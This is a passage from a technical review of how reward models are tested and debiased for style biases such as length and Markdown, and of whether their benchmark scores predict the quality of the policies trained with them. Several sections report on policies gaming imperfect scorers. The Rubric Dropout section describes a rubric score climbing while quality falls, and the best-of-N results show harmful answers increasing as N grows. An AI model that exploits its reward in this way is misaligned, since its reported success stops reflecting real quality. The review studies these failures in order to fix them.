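2. For each training pair, compare its loss across these versions with their loss on RM-Bench. If the versions that do better on the pair also do better on Hard, giving the pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy.
3. Choose a target for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, and calculate a weight for every pair that should move the losses towards it.
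4. Train a new reward model with those weights.

The measure in the second step is called the susceptibility. For training pair $j$ and RM-Bench loss $\phi$, it is

$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j - L\big]$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the sampled versions. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower $\phi$. About 5% of the pairs ended up with negative weights, and Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these.

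The main target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the Normal and Hard losses. As already described, Easy accuracy fell and Hard accuracy rose by about 14 points each. Normal accuracy fell slightly, even though the target included a lower Normal loss. The reward model had therefore become no better at detecting errors, which suggests that only its weight on style had changed.

The results by domain support this explanation better in some places than in others:

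| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Math | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

On Chat, Hard accuracy more than doubled while Normal accuracy hardly moved, so the original reward model must have been able to recognise many of the correct answers it had scored too low.

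Even in chat, style still affected individual scores. Easy and Hard accuracy became almost equal, so style no longer favoured either response on average, but both were about 9 points below Normal accuracy. If style had no effect, all three would be equal. A more elaborate style probably now raised the scores of some responses and lowered the scores of others. In the earlier formula, $\Phi(a + k\,d)$, $k$ would then average zero but vary between items, and a standard deviation of about 1 in $k$ would produce roughly these accuracies. Some of the gap could also come from shortened responses that had lost the error or the useful part of the answer.

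In code, the reward model remained near chance when the styles matched and still preferred the more elaborate program when they differed. Its style preference in code apparently depends on something the new weights did not affect.

The clearest exception is the safety prompts that should get an answer, where normal accuracy fell by 16.8 points. That drop accounts for nearly all of the overall 1.5-point fall. Wang and colleagues traced much of it to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen response was more than twice as long. These pairs received an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Some of them were useful examples of an answer being better than a needless refusal, so reducing their weight removed that information along with the length preference.

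To test this, Wang and colleagues set the weights of those pairs back to 1 and retrained. Normal accuracy on these prompts then fell by 4.5 points instead of 16.8, and Easy accuracy fell by 13.3 instead of 44.1. Overall accuracy on Hard rose by 14.6 points, slightly more than before.

The main target mostly affected length. Pairs with a longer chosen response tended to get lower weights, with a correlation of −0.23 between the weight and the difference in word count. The weights correlated less with lists and headings, and those correlations nearly disappeared among pairs of similar length. But the method did more than penalise length. When Wang and colleagues set the weights by length alone, Hard accuracy was higher than Easy accuracy, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell much further.

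### Switching off features

SteerRM, a method from Sun and colleagues, tests a different part of style. It switches off ten sparse autoencoder features associated with Markdown and rebuilds the activations from the rest. To choose the ten, they ranked the features by how much more active each was on Markdown text than on the same words without markup, and by how consistent that difference was.

One of these features responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. Most of the leading candidates were in layers 1 to 3 of the model's 32, which suggests that the reward model detects formatting in its early layers. But Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders reproduced the reward model's activations poorly after that. They could have missed features in later layers.

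The following table compares the changes in accuracy from several interventions, in percentage points:

| Intervention | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, main target | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Patterning, separate targets for each domain | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| SteerRM, average over six reward models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| SteerRM on the Tulu 3 reward model, with Skywork's features | −37.7 | −10.4 | +28.4 |
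| Subtracting the average Markdown difference from Skywork | −68.1 | −20.9 | +34.2 |

The two interventions with the largest gains on Hard also had the largest losses on Normal, so they weakened error detection as well as the style preference. The other three changed Normal accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Patterning with separate targets also preserved accuracy on the safety prompts that should get an answer, but it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the main target.

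The Tulu result shows that the same feature can have a different role in another reward model. When Sun and colleagues used features they had identified in Tulu itself, its Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 44.2% and its Normal accuracy barely changed. With Skywork's features, Hard accuracy reached 62.3%, but Normal accuracy fell to 63.4%, probably because Tulu also used some of those features to assess content.

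*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also uses sparse autoencoders to find features that become unusually active when an edit reverses the reward model's preference. A small classifier could separate the edited pairs from ordinary ones much more accurately with these features than with the raw activations. The study also tests two corrections. One suppresses the features that the edits activate most, and the other trains a small network to adjust the score based on all the features. Both substantially reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and made-up content while preserving performance on ordinary pairs.

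This is evidence that the reversals depend on identifiable features inside the reward model. But the method finds those features by comparing edited with unedited text, so some may respond only to the added warnings or the trigger word. Suppressing those would fix these failures without making the reward model more stable in general.

### Editing only the reward head

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, a different team from RM-Bench's, changed only the last step of scoring. In the reward models they tested, a linear reward head turns the internal representation $h$ of a prompt and response into a score:

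$$R(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$$

BiasReducer changes only the weights $w$, so any new ability to rank responses must come from information that was already in $h$.

The method first trains an encoder to recognise attributes such as length and confidence in $h$. Word counts and deliberate rewrites help to establish what each of the encoder's outputs measures. For each attribute $a$, BiasReducer then finds the direction $C_a$ in which $h$ varies with the attribute, and reduces the head's weight in that direction. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the new weights are

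$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. The method chooses the strength that changes the scores most without losing more than a fixed amount of accuracy on other preference pairs. On a new dataset, it selects the edits for the attributes that influence the scores most, without using the preference labels.

A simplified example shows what such an edit can and can't fix. Suppose $h$ contains only two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and the head has weights $(2, 1)$:

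| Response | $h$ | Score with weights $(2, 1)$ | Score with weights $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | $(1, 0)$ | 2 | 0 |
| Short and correct | $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 |

The original head scores the wrong answer higher. Removing the weight on length reverses the order because the head already gave some weight to correctness. If the original weights had been $(2, 0)$, the edit would have produced a tie, because the head would have given no weight to the information about correctness in $h$. If $h$ contained no information about correctness, changing the head could not help.

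The version of BiasReducer that combines several edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8% across five reward models, and each model gained 5 to 13 points. The average gain was 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 points on a set of human votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. These results suggest the reward models had often represented the relevant difference but given too much weight to something else.

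The gain in Hard accuracy isn't enough to establish this, because a new preference for short answers would also raise Hard accuracy. The limit on lost accuracy makes a large shift toward short answers less likely, but Normal accuracy is the more direct check.

The starting scores are also higher than those RM-Bench published. InternLM2-7B-Reward, for example, starts at 58.3%, compared with 45.1% in 2024. Weighting all items equally, instead of all domains, would explain most of that difference.

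### What a pass leaves open

A reward model can pass a test for the wrong reason, as the altered Skywork model did on most of the Hard comparisons by preferring plainer text. Similarly, if every injected error makes the response slightly longer, a reward model that prefers short responses will pass without detecting any of the errors. The tester can check for this by including errors that shorten the response.

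A pass may also apply to only one kind of edit. In the politeness test by Sun and colleagues, SteerRM restored the accuracy that Skywork had lost, but only after they identified a new set of features from pairs that differed in politeness. Their success with Markdown was therefore no evidence that the same ten features would help with politeness. The test also had only 200 pairs, and the original drop in accuracy amounts to nine pairs.

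Requiring a reward model to pass several comparisons at once rules out more of the wrong reasons for passing. In RM-Bench, a reward model could have to pass all nine comparisons for an item, which means scoring every version of the correct response above every version of the incorrect one. A reward model that judged only style rank would never do this, because it would fail all the Hard comparisons. Random scores would do it 5% of the time, since 36 of the 720 possible orders of six responses put the three correct ones first. Passing all nine would be good evidence that neither length nor Markdown decided the result, but the reward model might still miss a different error in the same answer.

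## Whether failures predict worse trained models

Developers test reward models mainly to train better policies. A reward model that fails many directional tests may still train a good policy, depending on which responses the policy writes and how strongly training pushes it towards high scores.

### When a wrong ranking matters

A wrong ranking does no harm if the policy never writes the overrated response. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates a type of wrong answer that the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. If developers keep the highest-scoring of 16 responses, the chance that at least one is this type of answer is 1.6%. If they keep the highest-scoring of 1,000, the chance is 63%, and when such an answer is present, the reward model will usually pick it. The same fault therefore does more harm as developers search harder for high scores.

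Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores, but more gradually. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how this works for a simplified policy with a single prompt. The policy assigns each response $y$ a number, the logit, which determines its probability $\pi(y)$. If the responses have nothing in common, the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(R(y) - V\big)$$

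where $V$ is the average reward of the policy's responses. If $V$ is 0, a response with probability 0.2 and reward 0.5 gains at a rate of 0.1. A response with probability 0.0001 and reward 1 gains at a rate of only 0.0001, even though its reward is higher.

The effect of an error therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model:

- Overrating a bad response usually does little harm if its score is still below $V$, or if the policy almost never writes it.
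- If a bad response scores above the best one, the policy may learn to write it. Even a middling score can slow training if the bad response is common.
- Underrating a mediocre response can help. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. Trained on the true rewards, the policy stalled on the mediocre response. When the researchers lowered that response's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

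In a real language model, responses share features, so rewarding one long answer also makes other long answers more likely. A reward model's general preference for length is therefore probably more dangerous than an isolated mistake, because the policy can exploit it on almost any prompt.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy exploiting an imperfect scorer, in this case a rubric rather than a learned reward model. During training on medical questions, the rubric score and a more trusted "gold" score both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the rubric score had reached 72%, but the gold score had fallen, and the gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 points. Earlier work had found the same pattern with learned reward models.

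### RM-Bench's evidence from four reward models

Liu and colleagues checked whether RM-Bench scores predict policy performance, using four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series. Each reward model was trained on 60,000 pairs from a different preference dataset and had a matching policy, trained under the same settings with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers compared the policies on two benchmarks each for math, code and safety.

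RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). These p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each combination of reward model and task type. Assuming 12 points, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.04 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The intervals overlap too much for the experiment to show which benchmark predicts policy performance better.

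Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because each reward model contributes three of the points. With four reward models, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. The result is a reason to run a larger study, but it does not establish that failing RM-Bench leads to a worse policy.

Liu and colleagues also chose the metric separately for each task type. They used Hard accuracy for math and safety, where style varies, and Normal accuracy for code, where they expected it to be more consistent. The choice matters a lot for these four reward models:

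| Training data | Math, Normal | Math, Hard | Code, Normal | Code, Hard | Chat, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 56.3% | 36.0% | 50.7% | 43.9% | 52.8% |
| StackExchange | 51.2% | 15.9% | 53.7% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Nectar | 47.8% | 63.6% | 49.1% | 55.4% | 15.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 50.9% | 13.9% | 50.6% | 15.5% | 12.6% |

In code, the Nectar model has the lowest Normal accuracy and the highest Hard accuracy. All four Normal scores are so close to 50% that their order could easily be due to chance. In math, Nectar has by far the highest Hard accuracy, but its Normal accuracy is below 50% and its Easy accuracy is only 32.1%. It gives plainer solutions higher scores, and there is no sign that it scores solutions higher for being correct. The reason for treating code differently is plausible, but choosing between two metrics for each of three task types allows eight combinations, and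 the reported correlation uses one of them.

Liu and colleagues also measured the policies' own style bias. They evaluated the policies on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that can adjust its results for length and Markdown, and checked how much the adjustment changed each policy's score. Policies relied less on style when their reward models had higher Hard accuracy in chat.

This comparison is more direct because it measures the same preference in the reward model and the policy. However, three of the reward models scored between 12.6% and 20.2% on Hard chat, so the trend depends heavily on the fourth, which was trained on HH-RLHF. Any other feature of that dataset that leads to plainer answers would produce the same pattern.

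### A larger comparison

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model not yet trained on preferences. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO.

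They also list RM-Bench scores for these 17, from which we can calculate how well RM-Bench predicts both outcomes:

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Without three deliberately bad ones | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine that match the policy | 0.49 | −0.32 |

The three bad reward models were trained on reversed preferences. The worst scored 33.1% on RM-Bench and reduced the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. RM-Bench easily identifies failures like this, which explains the high correlations in the first row.

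The nine matching reward models came from the same family as the policy and were trained on similar prompts. The policies trained with them all ended with scores between 59.5 and 60.7, so there was little difference to predict. A correlation of −0.32 among nine models could easily arise by chance.

The strong negative correlation comes from the other five, which differed from the policy in their base model or training prompts. Three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These three had the highest RM-Bench scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. The same language model wrote the responses in both experiments, so these reward models could rank its initial responses well. The problem arose during training, perhaps because the policy moved towards responses that the reward models overrated. Malik and colleagues advise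 developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

The RM-Bench figures appear to be overall averages, which can hide a strong style bias. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Hard accuracy would have predicted the PPO results better.

### Matching the test to the policy

If many ranking errors are harmless, leaving them out should make accuracy a better predictor. Shang and colleagues tried this by ignoring a wrong ranking when the rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. For a single pair, the requirement becomes

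$$R(x,y_r) < \max\big\{R(x,y_c),\ V(x)\big\}$$

The researchers trained each of four small language models three times with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted how much the trained models improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations remained below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

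Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help, so improbable responses are not the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly in these experiments. Another possible reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the margin, which reinforcement learning uses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of a policy's responses, even if it ranks them correctly.

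A test may predict policy performance better when its subject matches the policy's task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in policy performance, while scores on the paper's own test of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. Malik and colleagues found that the math part of RewardBench 2 was an especially good predictor of best-of-16 results in math and code.

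While building their factuality test, Malik and colleagues found that reward models were worse at rejecting mistakes that language models had made naturally than mistakes made on instruction. A test with injected errors may therefore overestimate how well a reward model will catch a policy's own mistakes.

### Training a policy with a more consistent reward model

Comparing unrelated reward models leaves many differences uncontrolled. Shen and colleagues instead changed one reward model and trained a policy with each version. They first proposed two ways to improve scores on Contrast Instructions, their test of whether a reward model matches responses to instructions:

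- **ConvexDA** changes the training data. A program makes five versions of each response pair by substituting synonyms, and plots them by meaning in two dimensions. One of the versions on the outer edge then replaces the original pair, so the amount of training data stays the same.
- **RewardFusion** changes the scoring. It finds training examples that are very similar to the response being scored and averages all their rewards, giving more weight to closer matches.

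Together they raised response consistency from 53.6% to 57.3% and instruction consistency from 49.4% to 54.1%, still far below the human scores of more than 80%.

Shen and colleagues used neither method in the RLHF experiment. Instead, they trained the reward model further on examples in the same format as Contrast Instructions, taken from the training part of StackExchange, a collection of questions and answers. Across their four datasets, this kind of training raised response consistency to 64.2% and instruction consistency to 62.9%. They call these gains unfair because the training examples had the same format as the test. Accuracy on ordinary pairs rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%.

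They then trained two LLaMA-7B policies, one with each reward model. Human raters judged the policies' answers to 500 StackExchange questions, and GPT-4 scored them from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of challenging conversations:

| Measure | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |
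| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |

Of the three human measures, only usefulness showed a statistically significant gain. Shen and colleagues judged usefulness by whether a response is a useful and direct answer to the question, a criterion taken from earlier work. The result makes sense because the extra training taught the reward model to match answers to questions but did little to help it check facts.

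With 500 questions, the difference between these two policies is unlikely to be due to which questions were sampled. But the experiment compares only one policy from each reward model, so we can't tell how much the result would vary between training runs. The extra training may also have improved the reward model in ways other than consistency.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a large difference in performance between two policies, which the benchmark accuracy of their reward models did not predict. They compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write an assessment of two responses before choosing one. They trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each, under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and fell sharply with RRM-32B.

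The two reward models were almost equally accurate, but often gave different reasons for their verdicts. Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with an unsound explanation "spurious correctness". In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is clinical. The reward model correctly chooses the sympathetic response, but the reason it gives is that bullet points make the response easier to read.

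To measure this, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and identified the decisive reasons in it. It then checked whether the reward model's explanation contained them. The table gives each reward model's accuracy and the share of its correct verdicts with explanations that failed this check:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound, Qwen3-14B | Unsound, RRM-32B |
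|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Lai and colleagues propose the Fidelity Score, the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a sound explanation. It correlated with policy performance at 0.92 to 0.96 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

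This advantage depends heavily on RRM-32B. The reported correlations fit seven reward models: RRM-32B and six for which the paper lists full policy results. Recalculating them for those six gives:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity Score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The Fidelity Score still predicts better, but the gap is much smaller, and six closely related reward models are too few to measure it precisely.

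The score may also favour models that reason like Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a pair can have several valid explanations. They point out that strong models from other companies also had low rates of spurious correctness, which suggests that the reference explanations are not specific to Gemini. A harder problem is that a written explanation may not reflect what determined the verdict.

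The R-Align training method rewards a generative reward model only when both its verdict and its explanation are right. A policy trained with the 14B version averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 when the reward model had learned from verdicts alone.

The three benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary preference comparisons, although RewardBench 2 includes some deliberately induced errors. A directional test could look for the same fault without relying on the explanation, by moving the bullet points to the clinical response and checking whether the verdict changes. This would also work for reward models that give only a score. Lai and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results don't show whether RM-Bench's Hard accuracy would have predicted RRM-32B's failure.

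## Training reward models on counterfactual pairs

When a reward model fails a directional expectation test, developers can add similar pairs to its training data, a method called counterfactual augmentation. A reward model that then improves on edited pairs may have become better at judging content, or only more familiar with the edits. The same doubt applies to the gains on Contrast Instructions that Shen and colleagues called unfair.

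### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

The method comes from text classification. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit IMDb film reviews instead of labelling them. The workers had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions and kept one revision of each review, leaving 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing.

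If most reviews of horror films are negative, a classifier can lower its loss by treating the word "horror" as negative. After the editing, each of those negative reviews has a positive version that also contains "horror", so the word no longer predicts the label.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, on each set of reviews:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
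|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The classifier trained only on revised reviews did badly on the originals, presumably because the editing had reversed the incidental associations as well as the sentiment. Training on both sets improved results on both kinds of review, but the large gain was on revised reviews, which came from the same pool of editors, following the same instructions, as the revised training reviews. The gain on original reviews was only 2.4 points, which could be chance with 488 test reviews, and the combined training set was also twice as large.

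*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) checked whether the amount of data explained such gains on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Adding edited examples improved performance on other datasets, but a similar number of ordinary examples worked just as well. The edited examples could also make models less robust to difficult test cases. The paper still recommends edited examples for testing.

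Joshi and He (2021) found in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that such training can fail to generalise when the edits cover only some of the relevant features. Suppose an editor makes a negative review positive by changing its adjectives but overlooks the remark "I checked my watch twice." The remark now appears once with each label, so it looks irrelevant in the data, just like the word "horror".

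Kaushik and colleagues' data show how easily this could happen. When two workers edited the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed, so each left alone much of what the other changed.

Larger edits are one possible remedy. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer et al., 2022) generated looser rewrites with more varied language. In some settings, training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than training on hand-edited reviews did.

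### CROME

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, developed CROME, a method for training reward models on edited pairs. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, and took these steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance.
2. For each attribute, Gemini rewrites the rejected answer to improve it and the chosen answer to make it worse, with instructions to change as little else as possible. The improved version should beat its original, and the original should beat the worsened version.
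3. The researchers take pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, attach them to an unrelated question and label them as ties. These are the neutral pairs.
4. They filter the new pairs, keeping those that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original one.

The original pairs and the pairs that differ in one attribute use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With $\Delta$ for the margin, the neutral pairs use a loss that is lowest when the two scores are equal:

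$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The tie loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero and 1.13 at a margin of 2 in either direction. The total loss is the sum of both kinds, with equal weight. (The paper's formula has an extra minus sign before the tie loss, which would push the scores apart, but the text makes the intention clear.)

Neutral pairs are needed because training only on pairs that differ in accuracy can leave a length bias in place. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for each unit of length and 1 point for each unit of accuracy. If two answers have the same length but differ in accuracy, the length weight doesn't affect their difference in reward, so training on that pair raises the accuracy weight and leaves the length weight at 2. Training on a tied pair with different lengths pushes the length weight towards zero.

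Anything the two responses in a preference pair share cancels out. In classification, by contrast, a single edited review can weaken an incidental association because the same words appear with opposite labels.

In practice, Gemini's rewrites change length and tone along with the intended attribute. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the error in the learned reward depends only logarithmically on the number of incidental attributes. One condition is that changing a relevant attribute leaves the incidental ones unchanged. They acknowledge that this condition often fails to hold, and use neutral pairs partly to correct for the unintended changes.

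They tried three kinds of neutral pair:

- **Unrelated question:** the default method, in which neither answer is relevant to the question.
- **Matched content:** Gemini rewrites the rejected answer so that its content matches the chosen one but its style stays the same.
- **Paraphrase:** Gemini rewords an answer, and the two versions count as equal.

Every version of CROME with neutral pairs did better than the version without them, as the example suggests. Neutral pairs that used unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, and those with matched content did best on reWordBench. None of the versions used neutral pairs alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pairs that differ in one attribute contribute.

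Training with unrelated questions doesn't require anyone to list the incidental attributes in advance or rewrite anything. But a reward model could learn to give all irrelevant answers similar scores and still prefer lists when the answers are relevant, which only a test on relevant answers can rule out.

### What CROME improved

Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs built from answers to other questions. RRM uses a similar amount of training data, so the comparison partly controls for quantity. These are the results for reward models based on Gemma 2 9B that score each response separately:

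| Test pairs | Standard | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| – Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| – Chat Hard | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| – Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| – Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

CROME's two-point lead over RRM on RewardBench comes from the safety category. CROME scored about a point lower than RRM on average across the other three categories, and more than three points lower on one of them, Chat Hard. Chat Hard is the category most like a directional test because its conversations contain subtle differences.

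The result on reWordBench is better evidence of robustness, because CROME beat RRM by four points without training on any of the benchmark's changes. The researchers rebuilt the benchmark from its description because the original wasn't public.

Srivastava and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a weaker editor, Gemma 3 27B, using reward models that read both responses together and pick one. CROME scored 72.7% on reWordBench with Gemini as the editor, eight points more than RRM, and 67.9% with Gemma, about three points more than RRM. They reasonably conclude that the method doesn't depend entirely on Gemini's knowledge. But the lead shrank by more than half with Gemma, so the editor's ability matters too.

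For best-of-$N$ selection, Gemma 2 9B wrote $N$ responses to each RewardBench prompt, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4 compared the choices. CROME's results against the standard reward model were:

| $N$ | CROME wins | Standard model wins | Ties | CROME's share, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
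| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

CROME and the standard model both won more comparisons as $N$ grew, probably because the two reward models picked the same response less often when they had more to choose from. When GPT-4 preferred one model's choice, it preferred CROME's about two-thirds of the time, regardless of $N$.

On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose with $N$ for every reward model, including CROME. Between $N=2$ and $N=32$, it rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the standard reward model and more slowly, from 32.2% to 39.4%, with CROME.

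### Teaching a reward model to dislike flattery and fluff

CROME avoids naming the incidental attributes, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues created training pairs for each of their five suspected biases. They started with Skywork preference pairs in which neither response showed the bias. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add the bias, and paired the result with the original chosen response.

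These labels are fairly reliable because the rejected response was already considered worse. The researchers made 500 to 1,000 pairs per attribute and trained the four reward models further on them. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data closer to ordinary conversations.

The next table shows the changes in skew and miscalibration in percentage points. Skew is how often the reward model favours the version with more of the attribute, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with most people.

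| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance would explain. For jargon, the reward models' skew fell from 47.5% to about 22%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. For length, it fell from 60.1% to about 45%, still well above the human figure of 33.7%.

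The results for structure show the problem with training pairs that assume a fixed direction of bias. The reward models had no excess preference for structure to correct, because people liked structured answers too, but every new pair marked the structured response as worse. Training lowered the skew anyway, and disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although that rise is within the margin of error. For sycophancy, the reward models already chose the agreeable answer slightly less often than people did, and training widened that gap.

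Average RewardBench scores stayed almost the same. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9% and reduced miscalibration by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, respectively. A developer can therefore correct several biases at once, but should first measure human preferences to learn which ones need it.

### Pulling paraphrases together

Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate individual responses, so the reward model learns to predict a rating $s$ instead of ranking pairs. Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrased each response $y$ into $\tilde{y}$. The loss for each example is

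$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 10. The first term rewards accurate ratings, and the second is the regulariser, which penalises any difference between the two versions.

Wu and colleagues compared this with plain augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another example with the same rating. The difference is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the correct rating is 3:

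| Score of original | Score of paraphrase | Loss with plain augmentation | Loss with the regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 10 = 10.25 |

Plain augmentation penalises both cases equally, while the regulariser penalises the inconsistent scores far more.

The table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, followed by accuracy after reWordBench's changes:

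| Category | Standard | Plain augmentation | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

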